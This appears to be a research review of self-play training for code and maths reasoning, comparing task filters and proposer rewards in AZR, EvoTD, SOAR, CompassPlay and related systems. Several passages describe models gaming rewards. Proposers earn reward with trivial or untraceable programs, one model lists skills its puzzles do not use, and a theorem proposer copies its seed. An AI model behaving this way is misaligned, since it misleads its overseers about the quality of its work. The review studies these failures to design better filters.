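A filter that rejected a task after a single hit would be too strict. AZR's running-totals task is a reasonable exercise, but it has a guess rate of 1% with random digits, so 300 draws would hit the target at least once 95% of the time. With a 5% threshold, the task would fail only if it got more than fifteen hits, and it would normally get about three. The untraceable program that returns a value modulo 4 would get about 75 hits and fail. With modulo 100, it would pass, but few solvers would guess a correct input, so a proposer would gain little by writing it.

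Running time could be a problem, because AZR's prompt allows programs to take up to ten seconds, so 300 runs could take 50 minutes. A short time limit would prevent this, but the filter would then provide less information about slow programs.

**Guessing without the program.** This check shows a solver only the target and the type of input, then measures how often it guesses a correct answer. The solver might copy the target, submit an empty list or try a familiar word such as "hello". Random inputs don't represent these guesses well. If such guesses often work, the task doesn't require reading the program. Eight attempts are too few, because eight failures show only that the success rate is below about 31%, at 95% confidence. Sixty failures lower that limit to 5%. These attempts should take less compute than normal ones, because the solver has no code to trace. Like random inputs, this check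 doesn't catch answers written in the code.

For composite programs, Zhao and colleagues suggested comparing the new program's result with the old one's, but left this for future work. Comparing them on one input isn't enough. A program that sums the absolute values in a list gives the same result as one that sums the values themselves on [1, 2, 3], but not on [1, −2, 3]. The filter should reject a composite only if the two programs give the same results on many varied inputs.

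### EvoTD's filter

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, put a stricter filter into a full training system. Their system, EvoTD, uses AZR's three task types, but the proposer is a separate model that training doesn't change, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments. It writes programs around a bank of 56 algorithmic skills, such as binary search, and then creates harder variants and combinations. A task must meet three conditions:

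V(t) = executability × skill alignment × learnability

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a task that fails any of them is discarded. Executability means the program runs without errors and within the time limit. For skill alignment, a language model reads the code and lists the skills the code uses, and the list must include the skill the proposer was asked for. For learnability, the current solver attempts the task ten times and must solve it at least once but not every time.

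AZR's reward uses the same two limits, but a task that scores zero still enters the buffer, whereas EvoTD discards it. An openly constant program would therefore usually be gone before it could serve as an example or an exercise. But the filter is less effective against tasks that the solver gets wrong by accident or right by luck. If s is the probability that one attempt succeeds, a task passes the learnability check with k attempts with probability

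1 − sᵏ − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Task | s | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open constant, one slip in a hundred | 0.99 | 10% | 39% |
| Hidden constant, one slip in ten | 0.9 | 65% | 99% |
| Untraceable value modulo 4 | 0.25 | 94% | nearly 100% |

More attempts make the filter weaker, because a single failure is enough for a trivial task to pass, and each extra attempt is another chance to fail. A narrower range of accepted solve rates would solve this. If a task had to have a solve rate of at most 80%, for example, more attempts would make the filter better at rejecting both constant programs. The modulo-4 program, with its solve rate of about 25%, would still pass.

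The skill check could stop some constant programs, but a program can run a binary search and then ignore the result. Pourcel and colleagues saw a model exploit a similar weakness in early experiments. When asked for puzzles that needed a particular combination of skills, it wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the skills in the description anyway. The system filed these puzzles under rare combinations and therefore showed them to the model more often, which spread the misleading descriptions. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without telling it which skills had been requested.

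EvoTD's audit also works from the code and doesn't name the target skill. But the code's comments can be misleading too. For example, the comments in AZR's matrix puzzle describe an elaborate reconstruction that never uses the items in the list.

In a separate test, Ye and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-mini, whether each of 337 tasks that combined several skills needed all of them. It judged that 313 (93%) did. This is encouraging, but it relies on a model's reading of the tasks. Running the programs on other inputs would have been a more direct way to find results that don't affect the output.

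In each round, EvoTD generated about 3,142 candidates to obtain 2,000 tasks, so the three checks together discarded about 36%. Ye and colleagues don't break that figure down by check. The learnability check took 5.5 of roughly 58 hours when they trained a reasoning model, and 1.9 of 26 hours when they trained a base model. The skill check took 0.7 hours in both cases.

The EvoTD paper credits the filter with making the system insensitive to the choice of proposer. When either of two open models replaced o4-mini, the solver's average score stayed between 42.3 and 42.5, compared with 39.1 before training. However, the paper includes no run of EvoTD without the filter, and three capable proposers might have produced similar results without it.

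### What happened when AZR removed leaked answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to deal with one source of trivial tasks, programs in which variables defined outside the function give away the answer. A simple case would look like this:

```python
weights = [3, 5, 7]
test_input = [4, 1, 9]

def f(numbers):
    return sum(n * w for n, w in zip(numbers, weights))
```

The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the proposer's input is [4, 1, 9], the target is 80, and the solver can copy the answer from the second line.

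Zhao and colleagues worried that such tasks would waste computation, so they wrote a procedure that deleted variables defined outside the function. Performance on the self-play tasks then dropped noticeably, though they give no figures. They offer two explanations:

- The proposer doesn't know about the deletion. It writes one program and receives a reward for another, which may make it harder to learn from the reward.
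- The solver may reason about the program even when the answer is in front of it, and learn something from doing so. They compare this to STaR, a 2022 training method in which a model sees the correct answer to a problem it failed and writes reasoning that leads to it.

The drop may have a simpler explanation. Zhao and colleagues measured it on the self-play tasks themselves, and a solver should do worse on a set of questions once the answers are removed from them. Its score could fall even if it was learning more. Scores on outside benchmarks would help to settle this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report any for this experiment.

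The deletion may also have broken working programs. In the example above, only `test_input` reveals the answer, but the function needs `weights`, so deleting both lines makes it crash. If this happened often, the proposer would have received −1 for many programs that worked before the deletion.

The first explanation and the broken programs are both arguments against editing proposals, not against filtering them. A filter could leave the code unchanged, try every value written in it as an input, and reject the task if one produces the target. Here, [4, 1, 9] gives the target, 80, which exposes the leak, while [3, 5, 7] gives 83. The proposer's reward would then depend on the program it wrote. The filter would still miss answers that require a small change to a value in the code, such as a string the solver has to reverse.

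The second explanation, if true, would also be a reason not to reject these tasks. But the comparison with STaR is imperfect. STaR removes the answer from the problem before it trains the model on the reasoning, so the model practises producing the reasoning without seeing the answer. In AZR the answer stays in the prompt, and a solver that copies it gets the full reward.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed comments and docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of functions. The proposer sometimes used these to explain what a program did. Removing them was supposed to make the tasks harder, but performance dropped significantly, though again no figures were published. They suggest that the code is the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and that the hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

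This seems plausible, and EvoTD deliberately gives hints. When the solver fails an induction task in all ten attempts, the proposer adds a hint in plain language, which brings some of these tasks back into the useful range. A comment that explains an algorithm also reveals less than a variable that contains the answer, because the solver still has to find an input. Zhao and colleagues stripped comments and outside variables only from the programs in the initial buffers and left later proposals unchanged.

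A system can also keep easy tasks but use them less often. ACES discards puzzles that its solver never solves, but keeps those that it always solves and gives them a difficulty score of zero. When ACES picks examples for the next prompt, it is about 148 times as likely to choose the hardest puzzle in a group as the easiest. A puzzle wrongly rated as easy can therefore still be used later. But if a group contains only one puzzle, ACES will use it as an example however easy it is.

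### Rewarding complexity and variety

Zhao and colleagues also tried extra rewards to steer the proposer away from simple and repetitive tasks. To encourage complexity, they used standard measures of program complexity, including the Halstead measure, which is based on the number of operators and operands in the code. To encourage variety, they tried rewarding the number of edits separating a new program from the examples in its prompt, and the 1 − p score applied to inputs or outputs. These two rewards closely resemble measures they tracked in ordinary runs.

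Neither variety reward made a significant difference. Zhao and colleagues give no separate result for complexity, but list it among the ideas that didn't help much. One reason may be that complexity and variety were already rising under the ordinary reward.

They also compared ways of combining the rewards. With r₀ as the learnability reward and r₁, r₂ and so on as the extra rewards, the four options were:

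- r₀ + (r₁ + r₂ + …)
- r₀ × (r₁ + r₂ + …)
- r₀ × (r₁ × r₂ × …)
- r₀ + (r₁ × r₂ × …)

Simple addition, the first option, gave the most stable training, possibly because the total varied less. But it discourages trivial tasks poorly. If every attempt at a task succeeds, r₀ is zero, so multiplying by it would cancel any bonus. With addition, a long constant program keeps its full complexity bonus, so the proposer earns more by padding a trivial program than by submitting a two-line version.

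## Proposer rewards that measure more than difficulty

A solve rate doesn't show what the solver would learn from a task. The untraceable modulo-4 program teaches it nothing, and other tasks teach something that doesn't help elsewhere:

```python
import unicodedata

def f(character):
    return unicodedata.name(character)
```

If the target is "LATIN SMALL LETTER THORN", the only answer is "þ". Training could raise a solver's recall of this letter from a quarter of its attempts to all of them, but it would not make the solver better at reversing other programs.

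*Socratic-SWE* (2026), which describes a self-improving system for coding agents, reports the same problem with software tasks. Many are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as needing specialist knowledge that the training data lacks. A moderately hard task that teaches a reusable repair pattern can therefore be more useful than a nearly impossible one.

### Training a copy of the solver

The most direct way to find out what a set of tasks teaches is to train on it and test the result. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that does this. Its proposer and solver both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the aim is to make progress on competition mathematics problems that the model failed in all of 128 attempts. The proposer never sees these problems. Each step of its training goes as follows:

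1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts a sample of 64 hard problems.
4. Every question in a set earns the same reward, the average gain in accuracy:

reward = accuracy after training on the set − accuracy before

The system then replaces the solver with one of the trained copies if recent rewards average more than one percentage point. Otherwise, it discards the copies.

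A set of constant programs would earn nothing under this rule, because practising on them wouldn't help with the hard problems. But a single constant program among 63 useful tasks would get full credit, so the proposer would need many sets to learn to avoid such programs. The measurement is also coarse, since one more correct answer out of 64 raises a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the gain needed to replace the solver.

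For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other proposers with AZR's learnability formula, using 32 attempts per question. They then trained fresh solvers on 128 questions from each proposer together with real hard problems. On held-out hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, solvers taught by SOAR's proposers found a correct answer within 32 attempts 19.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% for those taught by the learnability proposers and 9.6% for those trained without generated questions. On two other collections, the advantage over the learnability proposers was smaller, and in one case it disappeared.

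The learnability proposers were also less reliable, and one of the three produced questions from which solvers learned little or nothing. A set of 128 questions from the learnability proposers contained an estimated 11 or so distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's proposers. But only about a third of SOAR's questions came with fully correct answers, compared with 55% of the learnability proposers' questions. Wrong answers of this kind don't arise in AZR because the interpreter supplies the target output.

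SOAR's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. Each proposer step requires sixteen short training runs, or 3,200 over 200 steps. A full run occupied 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even though the model had only 3 billion parameters.

### Estimating the gain from gradients

CompassPlay tries to predict the benefit of a task without training on it. It needs reference problems with known solutions to represent what the solver should get better at. In the coding experiments, these are 32 problems from MATH's training set. The *reference loss*, L_ref, is lower when the solver assigns higher probability to their solutions, so a lower loss is better.

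The gradient of a loss lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Write g for the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the proposed task, g_ref for the gradient of the reference loss, and θ for the parameters. The estimate takes three steps:

1. A small training step of size η on the task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg.
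2. For a small change, the effect on the reference loss is roughly the sum, over all parameters, of the slope of the loss times the change in the parameter. That sum is −η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.
3. So the reference loss falls by

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

with an error that shrinks like η².

The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ depends on the length of g as well as its direction. Suppose a model has just two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3, and one with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1, although only the second points exactly the right way. A proposer could therefore raise its reward by writing tasks with longer gradients. *CompassPlay* removes the lengths and pays the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

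reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The two tasks now earn 0.6 and 1. The change discards information, since a small step of the same size on the first task would lower the reference loss three times as much. But the solver trains by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating the solution, so the length of g is a poor predictor of how far training will move the solver.

In a test with one run each, the cosine scored higher than the inner product late in training, by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics. The inner product had been ahead on mathematics until about step 160. Both runs estimated the gradients from reinforcement learning, whereas the main method uses the loss on known solutions. A run with reinforcement-learning gradients on both sides took 161 GPU-hours, compared with 93 for the main method, and scored lower for the same amount of compute.

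The cosine replaces AZR's reward only for tasks that the solver gets right in some but not all of its eight attempts. Other tasks receive a fixed penalty. An obviously constant program therefore still earns a low reward, and the new reward matters mainly for choosing among tasks of intermediate difficulty.

### When the recorded input is one of many

Computing the gradient g requires a correct solution. For an input-finding task, CompassPlay uses the proposer's own input, although the verifier accepts any input that produces the given output. When a program maps several inputs to the same output, g can depend on which of them is used.

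Suppose the program adds up a list, the target is 12, and the recorded input is [3, 4, 5]. The gradient gives the direction that makes the solver more likely to write [3, 4, 5] and less likely to write [12] or [6, 6], which are just as correct. Even a solver that fully understood the program could not predict which list was recorded, so part of the gradient reflects which lists the proposer tends to choose. This affects only which tasks the proposer learns to write and doesn't train the solver in the wrong direction, because the solver's own updates still depend on the verifier.

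The cosine reward may discourage the proposer from writing many-to-one programs. Suppose the useful part of a task's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the reference. If the arbitrary choice of input adds a part of length 2, at right angles to both the useful part and the reference, the cosine drops to 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. A lower reward would be desirable for a constant program, but AZR's running-totals task also has many valid inputs and would lose reward for no good reason. The cosine at least doesn't reward the extra length. Under the inner product, a proposer might gain by choosing odd inputs, since surprising answers tend to produce long gradients.

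The new reward could help most with the modulo-4 program. About 90% of the time, the solver gets some but not all of its attempts right, so the program usually qualifies for the cosine. But there is little reason to expect that learning to write one arbitrary number would help with mathematics, beyond any benefit from practising the answer format. The cosine should therefore be low, and it would replace the 0.65 that AZR gives on average. The same reasoning applies to a hidden constant that the solver gets wrong one time in ten, which would qualify 57% of the time. These are predictions from the formula, and the published ablations don't test them.

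Averaging over several correct inputs would reduce the dependence on one arbitrary choice. CompassPlay does something similar in theorem proving, averaging the gradients of up to four proofs that the solver found. An input-finding task could use the solver's accepted inputs instead of proofs.

### Gains over AZR's reward, and their price

*CompassPlay* compares the two rewards in AZR's loop, with the same 7-billion-parameter coder model and the same three random seeds. The cosine reward raised accuracy, averaged over steps 150 to 200, from 56.9% to 58.4% in coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics. Scores improved on all eight benchmarks, but the smallest gain, 0.45 points, was on the input-prediction half of CRUXEval.

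The coding gain is probably real, because neither method's average varied by much more than half a point between seeds. The mathematics gain is less certain, because CompassPlay's scores there had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is larger than the gain. CompassPlay also has an advantage that AZR's reward lacks, because its 32 reference problems steer the proposer towards skills that help with mathematics. The solver never trains on these problems, but one of the five mathematics benchmarks comes from the same collection.

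A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours with the cosine reward and 71 with AZR's. The table shows average accuracy on coding and mathematics for equal GPU-hours. It includes a version of SOAR that *CompassPlay* rebuilt for the same model because no public code was available.

| GPU-hours | CompassPlay: coding / maths | AZR's reward: coding / maths | Rebuilt SOAR: coding / maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.1 / 37.2 | 48.9 / 39.3 | 46.8 / 38.4 |
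| 40 | 53.2 / 43.2 | 55.0 / 43.7 | 43.9 / 34.4 |
| 60 | 57.2 / 47.1 | 57.4 / 46.9 | 45.8 / 32.4 |
| 69 | 57.9 / 48.8 | 56.9 / 48.1 | 45.8 / 32.4 |
| End of run | 59.2 / 50.6 (95 hours) | 57.6 / 47.9 (71 hours) | 42.2 / 33.2 (109 hours) |

For the first 60 GPU-hours, AZR's less compute-intensive reward performs about as well as CompassPlay's or better. CompassPlay leads only towards the end, by a point or less at 69 hours.

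The rebuilt SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, more than ten times as much per step as CompassPlay. The 256 proposals in each step received only two to four different reward values, so the proposer got very little information for that much compute. The final model did worse than the untrained one, which scored 46.6% on coding and 40.5% on mathematics. This result is a poor basis for judging SOAR itself, because it comes from a single run that was a tenth as long as the original ones and departed from the published method in five ways. For example, one model played both proposer and solver, which SOAR normally keeps separate.

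### Copying the reference

The same cosine reward went wrong in a second experiment, on theorem proving in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *CompassPlay* used separate proposer and solver models and 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received a seed theorem, which the solver had already proved, and had to write a new conjecture. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed, not from outside reference problems.

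This gives the proposer an easy way to earn a high reward. If the conjecture is the seed with different variable names, its proof will be nearly the same, so the cosine between the two gradients will be close to 1. The conjecture still counts as a task of intermediate difficulty if the solver proves it only some of the time.

The experiment measured copying by token overlap, which is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both a conjecture and its seed, divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for the reward had an overlap above 0.8. With a reward based on difficulty alone, the share was under 1% by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the cosine proposer's eligible conjectures were identical to their seeds once names and spacing were standardised.

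The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

An exact copy now earns zero. A conjecture with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 earns 0.045, while one with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.5 earns 0.2. Copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of the run at iteration 150. Token overlap is easy to reduce by renaming, but only 1% of the proposer's eligible conjectures at iteration 40 were pure renamings.

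With the novelty factor, the solver proved as many targets in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. It finished with 2,031 theorems, against 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Progress was slow by then, so proving even a few more theorems took many iterations. Over iterations 15 to 115, the combined reward averaged 13.6 more proved theorems than the difficulty reward. The cosine alone averaged 3.1 more, despite the copying, and novelty alone averaged 7.9 fewer. Each figure comes from one run, so the ranking is only suggestive.

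Hiding the reference problems from the proposer, as CompassPlay does in coding, may be a good idea under other rewards too. In early experiments with SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues found that proposers given example questions often copied them. AZR's proposer sees six past tasks, so a designer who used those tasks as the reference would probably also need a novelty factor, preferably one that compares the programs' outputs rather than their tokens.

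### Comparing a task with the solver's own progress

A reference set brings in outside data, which AZR was designed to avoid. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient reward that needs no reference set. The method starts with two small, randomly initialised models. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner trains to predict the bytes that the programs print. This is closer to output prediction than to input-finding, but the generator, as the proposer, has the same bad incentive.

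They first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But a program in their language can read random bytes and print them. Adding these bytes can make a sequence arbitrarily hard without giving the learner anything to discover, just as the modulo-4 program is hard but not instructive.

Their final reward compares each new sequence with what the learner has managed to learn so far:

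reward = |⟨g, P(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the sequence, θ_now is its current parameters, and θ_past is its parameters halfway through its training so far. P rescales each parameter's change as the learner's optimiser does. The idea is that useful patterns move the parameters consistently in one direction, while the effects of noise cancel out. The gradient for a sequence of random bytes should therefore not line up with the change in the learner's parameters. A sequence the learner has already mastered, such as an endless run of zeros, should have almost no gradient.

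The second of these properties depends on the length of g, which CompassPlay deliberately removes. A cosine can be high even when the solver has almost nothing left to learn from a task, so CompassPlay relies on the solve rate to exclude mastered tasks. Cowsik and colleagues have no solve rate, so they need the length to exclude them.

They tested variations of the reward on models with a million parameters, measuring how well the learner predicted real data it had never seen. On web text, the loss was 5.34 bits per byte with the full reward and 7.75 when uniformly random programs replaced the generator. Reversing the sign of the reward raised the loss to 10.62, which is worse than guessing bytes at random. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in each batch raised it only to 5.96. About three quarters of the improvement over random programs therefore did not depend on matching each program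 with its own reward, and must come from other parts of the system.

Rewarding the actual fall in loss after a training step worked much worse, at 7.40, and some of those runs went badly wrong. Progress measured over a single step therefore isn't necessarily a better reward than estimated progress. The tests didn't include a difficulty reward, so the case against it rests on the argument about random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues chose their formula after trying several at small scale, and their largest models had under 25 million parameters.

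### Puzzle duels

All of these rewards try to estimate what a task teaches. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) instead checks whether the proposer can solve its own task. It tests existing models, without training any, by having them set each other puzzles in the format of Schuster and colleagues, where the solver must find an input that makes a function return True.

In each round, the proposer writes a puzzle and a sample solution, and there are three possible results:

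- If the sample solution fails, the opponent scores a point.
- If the sample works and the opponent also finds a working input, nobody scores.
- If the sample works and the opponent fails, the proposer scores a point.

The opponent's input doesn't have to match the sample. The two models play 14 rounds, swapping roles after each one, and can see the earlier puzzles and their results. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models for about $2,400.

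Opponents solved 55.6% of the 12,852 puzzles, and another 28.2% failed because the proposer's own solution was wrong. The proposer scored on the remaining 16.3%. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Proposer | Opponent solved it | Own solution failed | Proposer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 9.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.9% | 54.2% | 6.9% |
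| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

Good solvers were usually good proposers, but the models differed more in proposing than in solving. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both solved about 98% of the valid puzzles they received, yet one scored far more often than the other as a proposer. The overall ranking agreed fairly well with established benchmarks (rank correlations from 0.69 to 0.84).

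Some puzzles had easy answers that the proposer had overlooked. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote one based on RSA encryption whose intended solution, 233341700023, took some number theory to find, but GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also worked. In another, GPT-5.5 disguised the first block of the Bitcoin ledger and asked for a number that would ordinarily take billions of guesses to find, but Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized it. Under the rules, neither puzzle earned its proposer a point, so models have a reason to look for such shortcuts before submitting.

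The rules also penalize impossible puzzles. Grok 4.20 wrote a function that returns True only if x equals zero and 1/x is negative, and offered −0.0 as the solution. Python raises an error when dividing by zero, including −0.0, so no input works and Grok lost the round.

The strongest proposers favoured hashing and cryptography. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and puzzles tagged as cryptography were among the hardest for three other models that Henniger and Poesia used as a common reference. This strategy is sensible in a duel, where a proposer isn't penalised for making a puzzle too hard for its opponent. Scoring puzzles this way would be a poor choice for training, because it would give the highest reward for tasks that the solver never solves.

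But requiring the proposer to supply a working solution discourages it from writing puzzles it can't solve, which AZR's approach does not. Suppose a proposer writes a puzzle that returns True when the untraceable program gives 3. If the proposer can't trace the program either, its sample solution works only a quarter of the time. It then scores in about 19% of rounds and gives away a point in 75%. AZR's proposer would earn nearly the maximum reward for the same program, and it never takes this risk because it doesn't need to know the output.

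A self-play system could introduce the risk by making the proposer predict the output before the interpreter runs, and rewarding it only if the prediction is right. That would discourage programs that nobody can trace. It could also lead the proposer to write very simple programs, which are the easiest to predict, so the system would still need to withhold the reward for tasks that the solver always gets right.

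## What training on input-finding tasks adds to reasoning

AZR trains only on programming tasks, but its largest gains are in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B and its coder variant. The two models' average scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, respectively, on six mathematics benchmarks, and by 3.2 and 5.0 points on three coding benchmarks. Something learned from the tasks evidently transfers to mathematics, but each model trains on three kinds of task at once, so these gains don't show how much the input-finding tasks contributed.

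### Removing task types

To find out what input-finding tasks add to reasoning, Zhao and colleagues retrained the base model with fewer task types. The table also gives the model's scores before training and after training only the solver.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
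| All three types | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| All three types, solver only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |

Adding abduction to deduction raised mathematics scores by 1.3 points and lowered coding scores by 0.4. Then adding induction raised mathematics by another 5.1 points and coding by 1.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all three types are essential. Their figures support this for induction, but the effect of abduction is too small to distinguish from chance.

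The mathematics average weights its six benchmarks equally, and two of them, the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, have only 30 problems each. One more correct AIME answer raises the average by 0.56 points, so two or three such answers could account for the whole gain from abduction. In coding, two more wrong answers on the 164 HumanEval+ problems could account for the loss.

Repeated AZR runs in *CompassPlay* also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The gain from abduction is smaller than that, while the gain from induction is more than three times as large. Researchers would need about eleven runs of each version to detect a 1.3-point effect reliably.

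*More* reports much less variation. It describes MORE, a variant of AZR that also rewards the model for choosing an efficient way to answer. Across three runs of its 7-billion-parameter base model, the mathematics average had a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, which would put a difference of 1.3 points far beyond chance. But a standard deviation that small would mean that the three averages lay within 0.34 points of each other. Solving one more AIME problem would change the average by more than that, and the runs didn't all solve the same number. Such close agreement is possible, but CompassPlay's wider spread seems safer to rely on.

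The ablation lacks the most useful comparison, a run with deduction and induction but no abduction. Abduction may matter more when the model also trains on induction, because induction tasks reuse programs from the abduction and deduction buffers. The programs written for input-finding tasks could then help the model even if it learned nothing from finding the inputs.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

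After AZR training, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scores about the same as the instruction-tuned version, which scores 56.3 in coding and 37.0 in mathematics. Matching it without human-written tasks is impressive, but the similar scores suggest that some of the overall gain came from drawing out abilities the base model already had, rather than from learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

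Chae and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They compared AZR's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models with the untrained versions on coding and AIME problems. The trained models did better when k was small but worse when k was large.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%, and that training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate of a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost always solves the first and solves the second 92% of the time, while the trained model can solve only the first.

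The drop that Chae and colleagues found at large k wasn't statistically significant, so AZR may not have lost any abilities. They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this claim rules out very little, since a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability. But a solution too rare to turn up in training never gets rewarded, so self-play may have a similar limit in practice.

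### Finding inputs by running programs forwards

Abduction may have added so little because of how the solver finds inputs. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, answers lengthened most on abduction tasks, where the solver tries inputs until one works, and only modestly on the other two types.

Since each trial is a small deduction task, a model that already practises deduction may gain little from abduction beyond more of that practice and some skill at choosing what to try next. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a controlled study of reinforcement learning on logic tasks, found a similar overlap, with deduction and abduction forming one of the two most strongly correlated pairs of tasks.

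Trial and error works best on many-to-one programs. AZR allows 8,096 tokens per answer, so if tracing a program once takes 200 tokens, the solver has room for about 40 trials. If one random input in ten produces the target output, the solver would find one 98% of the time. At one in a hundred, it would succeed 33% of the time, and at one in a million, almost never. Training therefore rewards trial and error unless the targets are hard enough to hit that the solver has to work backwards from the output. Longer answers alone don't show whether the model is learning to search or to work backwards.

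When longer answers reduced the model's reward, it wrote much less to find inputs. MORE can answer directly, with short or long written reasoning, or with code. It favoured direct answers and short reasoning for input-finding tasks, and used long reasoning more for predicting outputs and writing programs. MORE's reward adds 0.2 for a correct direct answer on a task the system rates as easy and subtracts 0.3 on one it rates as hard, so this preference suggests that many of the input-finding tasks were easy for the solver. From step 100, MORE's proposer also wrote simpler programs for input-finding than for output prediction.

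MORE's shorter answers didn't prevent transfer. Starting from the same base model as AZR, MORE scored 58.1 in coding and 42.3 in mathematics, compared with 55.2 and 38.4 for AZR. Across eight comparisons of base and coder models, its answers were 48% shorter on average.

However, MORE begins with supervised training on 10,826 existing mathematics questions, with some of the reasoning written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. This stage alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding it before ordinary AZR training lowered the coder model's overall average from 54.4 to 52.4. But MORE always trains on all three task types, so the comparison doesn't show how much abduction contributes.

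### Better scores at predicting inputs

If training on input-finding tasks helps, it should raise scores on the input half of CRUXEval, which also asks for an input given an output. *CompassPlay* reports these scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The scores after training are averages over steps 150 to 200, from three runs each except for solver-only training, which had one.

| Training | CRUXEval input | CRUXEval output | Coding average | Mathematics average |
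|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 58.1 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| AZR | 59.6 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 60.1 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

AZR raised the input score by 10.7 points, or about 85 of the 800 functions, and the output score by almost as much. Both may have improved because the model practised both kinds of task, but Gu and colleagues found that the two abilities usually go together, so practising deduction alone might have been enough. A run without abduction would settle this, but *CompassPlay* doesn't include one. CRUXEval makes up two thirds of the coding average, so much of the gain in that average comes from tests that closely resemble the training tasks.

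A higher score on input-finding tasks doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning about programs. A solver that had only learned to submit the target output as the input, or to try an empty list, would score higher on functions where those answers work. Practice at formatting answers could also raise the score. The published averages don't separate these effects from better reasoning.

*CodeReasoner* (2025) gives further evidence that training can improve input prediction. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained partly with reinforcement learning, scored 27.1% to 40.2% higher than earlier methods on three code-reasoning benchmarks and came close to GPT-4o on input and output prediction. The training covered several skills, so it is again unknown how much of the gain came from input-finding.

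Gains on CRUXEval may also shrink on larger programs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* argues that CRUXEval's simple functions make models look more capable than they are. In that study, models struggled with complicated real-world code even when the prompt showed the structure of the missing input and they only had to fill in the values.

### Training the solver alone

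In solver-only training, the proposer writes tasks but earns no reward for them. It still changes as the solver learns, because the two share weights. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 1.4 points lower overall when trained this way, and most of the drop came from mathematics.

*CompassPlay* found the benefit of proposer training in coding instead. Its solver-only run scored 1.9 points below AZR in coding but about the same in mathematics (48.0 against 47.7). The gaps were larger on individual mathematics benchmarks, where the solver-only run was 5.4 points ahead on MATH500 and 6.2 points behind on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. With only one solver-only run, neither of these larger gaps is strong evidence by itself.

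On CRUXEval's input half, the solver-only run achieved about 85% of AZR's gain. The remaining 1.6 points may be a real benefit of training the proposer, because AZR's three runs varied by only about 0.1 points on this test.

These results limit how much the learnability reward can have helped or harmed the solver overall. Without a reward, the proposer has no incentive either to avoid trivial programs or to write programs that depend on lucky guesses. If the reward had greatly improved the tasks, or filled the training data with tasks that depend on lucky guesses, the difference from solver-only training should have been larger. The reward may also have done both, with the effects roughly cancelling out.

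### Estimating how much there is to learn

Liu and colleagues approached the question by measuring the tasks themselves. They used epiplexity, a measure of how much reusable structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The formal definition starts with the model P that minimises

size of P + average surprise of the data under P

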